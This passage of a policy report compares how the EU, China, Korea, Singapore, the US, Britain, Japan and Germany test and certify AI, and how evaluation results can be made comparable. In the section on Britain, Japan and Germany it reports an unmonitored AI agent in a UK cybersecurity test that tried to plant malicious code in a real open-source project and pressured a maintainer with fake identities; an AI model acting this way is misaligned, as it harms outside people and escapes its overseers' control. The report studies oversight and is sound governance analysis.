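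The group based its legal argument on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that have legal effects. The group reasoned that if a finished standard is law, the public should be able to see how it was made.

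The Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and reviewing the results, but said it had no power to interfere in the technical content if a standard met the legal requirements. It also pointed out that anyone can comment during public enquiry, and that the European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after citation.

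The important choices happen during drafting, even though the distinction between drafts and law may be legally sound. If JTC 21 decided that 90% was enough for CV tools, it would also be deciding how many qualified applicants may lose an interview because of their file format. Engineers can measure that loss, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it applicants should accept. If the standard leaves the number out, the company selling the tool makes that decision instead.

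On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the claim that industry dominates, but outsiders cannot easily check the figure because the committee's online platform lists no affiliation for experts other than the national body that appointed them. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and a count of members does not show who writes the text. The Commission also defended a central role for industry, arguing that companies have the expertise and will be the main users of the standards.

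Four EU-funded groups represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests on the committee. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions' group leads the work on inclusiveness. The consumer group, ANEC, has experts in every working group and receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. The environmental group follows the AI work but seems to take little part in the technical discussions.

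In a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful. She still urged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open and made several suggestions.

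She found no administrative failings by the Commission, but her finding does not settle whether a private committee should decide how much risk to people's rights is tolerable. The campaigners can also fairly say that the public still cannot see who argued for what.

The Commission proposed wider reforms in October 2026 to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A faster process could also help consumer groups and unions, since its length is one of the main reasons they find taking part expensive. But if the reforms save time by shortening the public enquiry, people outside the committee will have less chance to object to a test or pass mark before it gains legal force.

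## How other countries test and certify AI

The EU's unfinished standards do not yet specify how well an AI system must perform. China has already written figures for this into a national standard. Korea has a law with binding duties, but certification there is voluntary. Singapore helps companies test finished products. The United States, Britain and Japan rely mainly on voluntary guidance and on national institutes that test models without certifying them. Britain and Japan share a row in the table because their institutes have similar roles.

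| | Who sets the criteria? | Do they bind? | Do they include tests or numbers? | Do they draw on the OECD or UNESCO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Government standards agencies, with companies and universities among the drafters | The standard is voluntary, but it supports a compulsory registration system | Yes, pass rates and topics, but providers write the questions | It lists only Chinese references |
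| Korea | The legislature and the science ministry | The duties do, but certification and the ministry's guideline do not | Mainly duties and checklists | The legal definition of an AI system is close to the OECD's |
| Singapore | A government agency and its non-profit foundation | No | Yes, test methods and software, but companies choose the pass mark | AI Verify's principles are consistent with the OECD's |
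| United States | NIST for general guidance, the administration for frontier models | Officially no | NIST's framework has none, and the administration has not published its criteria | NIST adapted OECD definitions |
| Britain and Japan | Ministries and national institutes | No | The institutes design tests but set no pass mark for products | Both governments' general AI principles build on the OECD's |

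### China's question banks and pass rates

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, especially those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Government research institutes and universities helped draft it, along with companies whose products it covers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

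The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks the Chinese standard as recommended, so companies do not have to follow it. However, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services that can shape public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard supports that process. A company that ignored the standard would probably have to persuade officials that another method was good enough.

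The standard lists 31 types of risk under five headings. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services such as medical information. The provider writes three banks of questions and tests its model on samples from them.

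| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

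The third question bank stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. Such a model would produce no unsafe content and refuse every forbidden question, but it would also refuse legitimate questions about Chinese history, religion or health.

Of the figures in the table, only the 90% rate is a requirement in the main text. The others come from an appendix of reference methods. A February 2024 predecessor, which CSET at Georgetown University translated into English, included the question banks in its main text. Moving them to an appendix gives providers more room to use other methods.

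The 90% rate applies to the model's answers before any filter removes unsafe ones. The provider must also detect harmful requests and employ staff to monitor the service. Users of the finished product should therefore see fewer unsafe answers than the rate suggests.

The standard fixes the number of questions on each type of risk, but doesn't specify how difficult they should be or how often to repeat them. One provider might ask directly for a racist joke, while another hides the same request in a long story. Both could report 93%, even though the second provider's model faced a harder test. Providers also have to update their question banks at least once a month, so one company's results from March and June may not be comparable either.

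An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank concern age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that answered all 25 badly would lose only 2.5 percentage points. A separate pass mark for each type of risk would catch this. Luck can also affect the result. A model that refuses only 93% of forbidden questions in the long run would have about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 300.

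The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it. This is sensible during development, but if a provider reused those questions in its final assessment, the model could pass because it had learned them, and the score would not show how it handled new ones.

The standard also requires providers to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" information. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Foreign evaluators could rarely repeat this check because companies seldom give outsiders their training data.

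UNESCO's Recommendation calls for standards with measurable levels of safety, and China's standard comes closest of the five routes. But its reference list contains only Chinese laws and standards, so there is no sign that UNESCO influenced it. Another government could reuse the method and perhaps the questions on discrimination, but it would learn little from a model's overall score, because a model could lose marks for content that "harms the national image", which many countries would not consider unsafe.

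In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies are competing so fiercely and releasing models so quickly.

### Korea's binding duties and voluntary certificates

Korea's AI Basic Act requires a company to check whether its product is high-impact before offering it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a company that is unsure, such as the maker of a CV-ranking tool, can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry normally takes 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30. Its answer settles whether the tool is legally high-impact but does not show how well the tool ranks applicants.

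Besides risk management and human oversight, Article 34 requires the provider of a high-impact tool to protect users and keep records. The provider also needs a plan for explaining the tool's results, main criteria and training data, as far as technically possible. It must keep its evidence for five years. It must also publish the main points of its plans, except for trade secrets, and the name and contact details of the person who oversees the tool. An applicant could therefore find out whom to contact about an unfair ranking, but might not find any test results.

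The Ministry of Science and ICT's non-binding guideline on these duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, turns them into questions that companies ask themselves. For example, a company asks whether it has assessed how severe and how frequent each risk is, and whether any remaining risk is acceptable. The company itself judges what is acceptable. The guideline includes a worked example on hiring, so the CV tool's maker can see what a completed file looks like.

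The guideline also reproduces a scoring method from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body. A company scores each risk from one to three on three factors: how far the AI departs from its goals and human values, when the harm would appear, and how widely it would spread. It then multiplies the scores, for a maximum of 27. This could help a company decide which risks to address first, but the scores are judgements rather than measurements of what the system does.

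Certification is voluntary under South Korea's AI Act. Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance", as quoted in ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law*. Under the ministry's guideline, companies above a certain size should have either an independent internal team or an outside body check their work.

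Public purchasing may encourage more testing than the threat of a fine does. South Korean government agencies have to give priority to high-impact products that have been assessed for their effects on people's rights. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a scheme the ministry proposed in May 2026 for confirming which AI products qualify for priority in public purchasing.

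The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. A company that neglects its duties for high-impact AI faces a fine only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. The ministry is postponing most investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

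Under Korea's Act, developers of the largest models may have to assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the ministry. This applies if a model's training took more than 10²⁶ operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could broadly affect fundamental rights. The compute threshold is ten times the one above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk. A model could therefore be subject to the EU's testing duty but not Korea's.

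The OECD's influence is clearest in the vocabulary of Korea's Act. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines an AI system as one that infers "predictions, recommendations, and decisions" with varying autonomy and adaptability. The OECD's definition is similar but also lists "content" as an output, whereas Korea defines generative AI separately.

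The ministry based the practical duties mainly on a TTA development guide, NIST's risk management framework and the EU AI Act. It cites the OECD for a list of generative AI risks, including convincing but false answers and job losses. The guideline matches each Korean duty to provisions in its three main sources, so the CV tool's maker could use one set of test records in both South Korea and the EU. Like the OECD's crosswalk, these matches do not establish that the provisions are equivalent.

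### Singapore's tests of working products

Singapore has concentrated on helping companies test their AI systems. In 2022, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) introduced AI Verify, which combines software tests with questions about a company's procedures. AI Verify covers eleven principles, including safety, robustness and fairness. A company receives a report on its system and decides for itself what result is acceptable.

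In 2023 IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's framework. A company that has completed AI Verify can use the crosswalk to find the corresponding American guidance and avoid describing the same test twice. AI Verify also has a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. Neither crosswalk makes an AI Verify report equivalent to a certificate.

In February 2025, Singapore's IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began an experiment that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and health care. The organisations' applications performed tasks such as summarising documents, answering questions, translating text and writing code.

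AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the rules for its pilot. Each application had to be in use or on its way to release. The tester had to come from a different organisation and examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. The tests had to measure how the application performed, so a review of the company's procedures was not enough. The pilot was therefore much closer to product testing than most national institutes' work on frontier models.

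Participants found it hard to decide what to test. Most were interested in accuracy and robustness, industry-specific rules, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications the public could use. Most built test data for the particular application, and many added adversarial attacks or simulations of unusual cases.

The two most popular ways to score answers were human review and a second language model acting as judge. Like the OECD, the AI Verify Foundation recommends checking the second model's judgements against people's. It also points out that simpler and cheaper methods sometimes work, such as the program that checks the refund chatbot's payments.

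The foundation also recommends testing an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, and considers this essential for AI agents. For example, the refund chatbot might consult last year's policy and still correctly refuse a refund by luck. A test of the reply alone would miss the fault, and the chatbot could fail when a customer asks about a rule that has changed.

The pilot was small, and its participants volunteered. Twelve of the 17 applications served users inside an organisation, so the pilot offers less evidence about products for the public. It shows how experienced testers approached these systems, but not how much the tests improved safety, because it did not compare tested applications with untested ones.

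Participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit testing firms. Accreditation would show that a firm was competent to test a hospital's AI, but not that the AI was good enough to use on patients.

IMDA followed the pilot with a draft set of voluntary guidelines, the Starter Kit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft covers four risks: false answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. Two of the pilot's lessons, which risks to examine and how to test for them, therefore quickly became guidance. A certification scheme would also need pass marks, and the pilot gives a reason to set them separately for each use, since a clinic can tolerate fewer false answers than a shop with a customer-service chatbot.

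### The American mix of guidance and pressure

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that Korea and Singapore both used, has four parts. A company assigns responsibilities (govern), describes the system and its setting (map), assesses the risks (measure) and acts on the results (manage). Under the framework, the company decides whether a system serves its purpose and whether development or release should go ahead, and it bases the amount of risk management on its own tolerance for risk. Like the OECD, NIST therefore lets the company set its own pass mark.

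NIST borrowed from the OECD, and Korea's ministry then built on NIST's work, so a company in Seoul may follow ideas that began at the OECD without reading an OECD text.

Testing frontier models is a separate activity. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, says CAISI's new mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. CAISI also helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

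The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to their models. Late that year, it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, though neither company needed a certificate to release its model.

Since June 2026 the US government has had more influence over releases. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions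 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A developer may therefore face serious consequences without knowing what result would satisfy officials. Keeping particular test questions secret is defensible, because developers could train their models to answer them and attackers could learn from them. The government could still publish the kinds of risk it tests for and how it decides. Without that information, other countries cannot tell whether an American decision to allow a release reflects a safety standard they share.

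### Britain, Japan and Germany

UK AISI also depends on companies' cooperation. As Wählisch points out, it cannot make a company submit a model, strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. If it criticizes a company harshly, it might lose access to the next model. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without revealing what the testers found, so such a mention does not show that UK AISI approved the model.

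On 12 October 2026, UK AISI published a plan to work with industry and others on the technical practices that frontier developers need most urgently. The plan could eventually influence certification. For example, if the institute and several companies agreed on how to monitor an AI agent, a standards body could turn their method into a standard, and a certifier could check whether a company followed it. The institute cannot make a standards body adopt the method.

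For ordinary products, the British government offers guidance on *AI assurance*, its term for measuring and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. Its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes methods such as bias audits and impact assessments. A company choosing a CV tool could use the guide to decide what evidence to request from the supplier, but the guide does not set an acceptable error rate.

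Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, has a similar advisory role. Its guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten subjects, including harmful output, fairness, privacy and robustness, and explains what to examine for each. It too lets the organisation running the test set the pass mark. Japan's 2025 law on AI relies mainly on cooperation and has no fines for companies whose systems perform badly.

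Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). It will analyse advanced models and work with other countries towards common standards. According to Wählisch, the government has not yet settled the institute's powers or its relationship with other agencies. Bitkom, a digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on frontier models that threaten national security and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as hiring and health care. That would bring its work closer to what certifiers examine under the EU AI Act.

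Germany can also learn from a British accident. In July 2026 an AI agent in a UK AISI cybersecurity test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Wählisch recommends continuous monitoring, strict limits on agents and independent reviews of serious incidents. If an institute's results ever counted towards a certificate, companies and the public would have even more reason to ask for outside checks on how it runs its tests.

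### From an institute's test to a certificate

None of these seven countries appears to have a certificate that depends on passing a test designed by its national institute. China's pass rates come closest to a certification criterion, but a standards committee set them, and they support registration rather than certification. Korea's Act provides for a national institute in one article and supports certification in another, but certification is optional. In the United States, government testing may affect a release, which can matter more to a developer than a certificate, but the criterion is not public.

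So when a national institute "translates" a principle into practice, it usually produces a test method or a finding that others may use. Suppose an institute runs the companion chatbot test suggested earlier, with 500 simulated conversations, and in 30 of them (6%) the chatbot fails to offer help to a suicidal teenager. The developer could fix the chatbot immediately. A standards body could adopt the conversations as a common test, and a legislature could require every companion chatbot to take it. Someone would still have to decide whether to set the maximum failure rate at 6%, 1% or zero.

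There are good reasons to keep the institutes' work separate from certification. Companies might share fewer unreleased models if a bad result could lose them a certificate. Institutes also need to change their tests whenever models improve, while companies preparing for certification need criteria that stay fixed long enough to meet. Many findings about frontier models cannot be expressed as a pass or a fail. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that the Kimi K3 model trailed leading American models in cyber capability, but the finding did not establish whether the model was safe enough for a bank to use.

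The drawback is that a serious finding may lead to no action. Wählisch warns that without a formal route from evaluation to action, Germany's institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing. An institute can sometimes persuade a developer to fix a problem, but the developers that most need outside pressure are probably not the most willing to listen.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led a wider assessment of 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance, which suggests that many governments have set up organisations faster than they have developed tests and compliance checks. Because the assessment relied on published arrangements, it may have missed confidential testing and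 cannot show how good the tests are.

Germany could connect its institute, DE-AISI, to enforcement more easily than Britain can, because the EU AI Act already gives authorities the power to order corrections. The government could require DE-AISI to send serious findings to the German regulator or the EU's AI Office, which could investigate. The tests could then have legal consequences even if no certificate depended on them.

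## What makes two institutes' results comparable

Suppose Korea's and France's institutes both test the companion chatbot described earlier by simulating conversations with a suicidal teenager. The Korean institute finds that the chatbot fails to offer help in 3% of conversations, and the French institute finds 9%. (These figures are invented.) The chatbot may be more dangerous in French, or the French testers may have tried each conversation more often, used a stricter judge or tested a newer version.

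Two results are *comparable* if the institutes either fixed or reported every part of the evaluation scenario that affects the score. Fixing a part means both institutes do it the same way. Reporting it means describing it in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test or allow for the difference. The pass mark doesn't affect the score, so it can differ between countries.

| Part of the test | How it could change the chatbot's score | What the institutes should fix or report |
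|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | A teenager who hints at suicide may get a worse reply than one who mentions it directly | The full text of the messages and instructions |
| Sampling settings | The chatbot chooses its words partly at random | The settings that control randomness, reasoning and length |
| Tools | A chatbot that can search the web may find a local helpline | The tools available and whether they worked |
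| Number of attempts | More attempts give the chatbot more chances to fail | Attempts per conversation and how the institute combined them |
| Scoring rule | A helpline number with no other support may or may not count as help | The rule, with examples |
| Judge | A judge may miss failures or object to good replies | Who or what the judge is, its instructions and its error rates |
| Sample size | Luck matters more in a small test | The number of conversations and the margin of error |
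| Model version | The company may have updated the chatbot between the tests | The exact version, the date and the company running it |

### Prompts, settings and versions

Test details that look trivial can change a model's score. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that performance can shift a lot if the evaluator changes the spacing of the text or leaves out formatting that the model saw in training. The question format matters too. One institute could ask the chatbot to answer the teenager in its own words, while another asks it to choose the best of four replies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats.

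A setting called *temperature* controls how random a model's choice of words is. Even at zero, answers can vary from run to run, partly because the company running the model processes several requests together, as NAAIMES explains in its July 2026 guidance. Another setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. More reasoning usually improves performance but costs more, so a well-funded institute might get better results from the same model.

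Tools can change what a test measures. A model with internet access might look up the answers instead of working them out.

Two institutes may also test different systems under the same name. Companies that host the same model sometimes limit how much text it can read, or store its internal numbers less precisely to save money, and NAAIMES warns that the model's capabilities can differ materially as a result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. If Korea tested the chatbot in March and France tested it in June, a record of the versions would at least keep people from mistaking the effect of an update for an effect of the French language. The institutes could retest the March version only if the company had kept it.

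### The number of attempts

Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 2% of single attempts at a conversation. The Korean institute tries each conversation once and reports a failure rate of 2%. The French institute tries each one 50 times and counts the conversations that went wrong at least once. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in a conversation is

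1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

As with the refund chatbot, both figures are correct. The 2% figure is more useful to a parent who wants to know what will probably happen the next time a child asks for help, while the 64% figure is more useful for judging what a persistent user could get from the chatbot.

A reader who knows the number of attempts can convert one figure into the other, but only if every conversation carries the same risk. A second chatbot might fail every time in two of 100 test conversations and never in the other 98. It would also fail in 2% of single attempts. But after 50 attempts at each conversation, about 64 conversations would have gone wrong for the first chatbot and only two for the second, whose developer would know which conversations to fix.

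Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. The researchers ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. Two agents with the same average score could therefore differ greatly in how predictably they failed. The draft treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, so the researchers urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of its evaluation guidance.

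### The judge

Now suppose both institutes use the same 2,000 conversations, and the chatbot really fails in 100 of them, or 5%. Each institute uses a language model to judge the replies. Both judges catch 90% of the failures, but the Korean judge correctly passes 99% of the good replies and the French judge only 95%. Both governments allow a failure rate of up to 6%.

| | Korean judge | French judge |
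|---|---|---|
| Real failures caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Good replies wrongly counted as failures | 19 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Total counted as failures | 109 of 2,000 | 185 of 2,000 |
| Measured failure rate | 5.45% | 9.25% |
| Result with a 6% limit | Pass | Fail |

The chatbot behaved identically in both countries, but it passes in one and fails in the other. Because most of its replies are good, even a small rate of false alarms means that the French judge flags more good replies than bad ones.

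If the institutes know how often their judges make mistakes, they can correct for it:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

For France, this is (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5%. Korea's figures also give 5%. The judges' error rates are hard to measure. A random sample of 200 replies checked by people would contain only about ten real failures, too few to tell whether the judge catches 90% of them or 70%. The institutes would do better to add a set of replies that people have already identified as failures. They should also check each language separately, since a judge may be less accurate in Korean than in English.

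Real judges can differ much more than the two in the example. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected 13 open models' answers to the questions in five safety benchmarks, then scored the same answers with all five benchmarks' methods. For the questions in one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the share of answers counted as unsafe depended heavily on the scoring method.

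| Scoring method | Answers counted as unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The 97% figure is extreme because ForbiddenQuestions' method counted almost any real answer as unsafe. The other four figures still range from 12% to 45%. Much of this difference comes from the scoring rules rather than mistakes by the judge. HarmEval counts an answer as unsafe if it raises an ethical concern, whereas JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. Two institutes could therefore both report "unsafe answers" but be measuring quite different things.

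Changing the scoring method generally moved the results more than changing the questions did, though this was true for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the finding suggestive. The scoring method also affected the models' ranking. Some of the safest and least safe models stayed near the same end, but the rank of one model adapted for finance spanned nine places. This matters for certification if models in the middle of the ranking are also close to the pass mark. The benchmarks ranked models fairly consistently on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, so countries may find fraud results easier to compare.

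Judging agents is also difficult. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes 2,160 runs of the tau2-bench benchmark, each scored by both the benchmark's own method and a language model. The two agreed on only 56.2% of the runs. The language model was much more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark's method failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark's method passed. Some of those 929 passes may have been correct, though. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a related test of customer-service agents, had penalised some agents for correct work.

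Institutes need to publish the judge's full instructions as well as its name, because the instructions affect its accuracy. In one experiment in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a detailed scoring guide with a one-sentence instruction reduced a judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. Changing the judge's temperature made a difference of at most 0.6 points. With another pair of models, the instructions had a different effect, which could even reverse on hard questions. Institutes therefore also need to check the judge's accuracy again whenever they use it on a new model.

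### The size of the sample

Suppose that an institute runs 100 conversations and the chatbot fails in five. The true failure rate may not be 5%, because another 100 conversations might have produced two failures or nine. A *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible rates. For a proportion *p* of failures in *n* trials, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If an institute repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

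| Failures | Conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 150 | 3,000 | 4.3% to 5.8% |

The chatbot failed in 5% of conversations in every row, but only the last row gives good evidence that the true rate is below 6%. One government might pass the chatbot whenever the measured rate is under the limit, while another might require the whole interval to be under it. They would reach opposite decisions about the first two rows, even with the same limit and data. A pass mark therefore needs a rule for dealing with uncertainty as well as a number.

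Small samples can also create false disagreements. If the Korean institute finds five failures in 100 conversations and the French institute finds ten, the gap could easily be due to chance, even though the chatbot appears twice as dangerous in French. The French interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4% and overlaps the Korean one.

Running the same 100 conversations 30 times is less informative than running 3,000 different ones, because it shows how much the chatbot's replies vary but reveals little about situations the test writers left out. According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft guidance distinguishes between these two sources of uncertainty. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST analysed results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and showed that more detailed statistical models can often measure the uncertainty more precisely. These uncertainty estimates do not correct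 for a biased judge or a badly worded prompt.

### What published results leave out

Most published results don't meet the definition of comparability. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric that they examined. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on answer length from 95.6%. For models and benchmarks that both developers and outsiders had reported on, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied about 17%.

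Results from more than one source are also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a result from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale.

These figures describe public reporting in general, not the work of national institutes, and the 181 cases may not be typical. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for sample size. Still, the figures suggest that a government should be cautious about comparing a developer's published score with its own institute's result.

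### What governments have agreed

El Filali and Bedar note that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Article 55 doesn't specify the protocols, but three documents from 2026 partly describe good practice.

NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary American guide to automated benchmark tests, appeared first. NIST published a draft on 30 January and accepted comments until the end of March. The guide is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft recommends that evaluators design tests for meaningful comparison, document their settings and qualify their claims. It also describes publishing test transcripts as an emerging practice, but doesn't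 prescribe a standard number of attempts or a standard judge. The International Network still cited it as a draft in July.

In February, the Network published a list of points its members agreed on, based partly on their meeting in San Diego. According to UK AISI, they agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods so others can repeat the test, and include estimates of uncertainty. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately and explain the main findings in terms policymakers can understand. The members also agreed that tests should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each. Such differences would be a good reason for the Korean and French institutes to compare their chatbot results.

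The members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- how much information to share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test complete AI systems as well as models

If one institute saves money by running fewer attempts and another by testing fewer languages, both choices may be sensible, but their results will be harder to compare.

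The February agreement also had a political side. NIST said it reflected many of the American centre's own efforts, including the draft guide, and that the United States takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims don't make the statistical advice less sound, since a Wilson interval is calculated the same way in every country. But they could affect the choice of which harms to measure, so other members have reason to pay attention to who proposes the tests.

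The Network's July guidance builds on the NIST draft and refers readers to it for more detail on many points. The table shows how the guidance deals with the eight parts of a test.

| Part of the test | What the Network recommends | What it leaves to evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Record every change and the reason for it | The prompts, and whether to use the same ones for every model |
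| Sampling settings | Document and justify them | The settings |
| Tools | Turn off internet access unless the test needs it | Most questions about agents |
| Number of attempts | Run several per question and record how many | The number |
| Scoring rule | Use the same criteria for all the results being compared | The criteria |
| Judge | Use the same judge and check it against people | Which judge to use and how accurate it must be |
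| Sample size | Where possible, calculate how many questions the test needs | The number and an acceptable margin of error |
| Model version | Record the version and the company hosting it | How long the version must remain available |

The guidance therefore mostly tells evaluators what to report and sets fewer rules for how they test. Some of this flexibility is justified. NAAIMES says evaluators should always score results in the same way, but whether they should use identical prompts depends on their goal. They should keep a prompt the same to find out whether it works better on one model than another, but may need to adapt it to find out the most that each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

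An evaluator who keeps changing a prompt until the score improves may end up with one that works only on the questions used to adjust it. NAAIMES therefore recommends setting aside some questions for the final test and not looking at them while adjusting the prompts. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final test. If the Korean institute followed this advice and the French institute didn't, their scores could differ even on the same benchmark.

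The guidance does not cover the companion chatbot test. It mainly covers tests of capability, whereas this test measures *propensity*, or how likely a chatbot is to behave in a certain way. According to UK AISI, the Network plans to write more guidance, particularly on agents. In the meantime, its members have published papers on some of the open questions. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust the results, although evaluators may have to withhold some sensitive test material.

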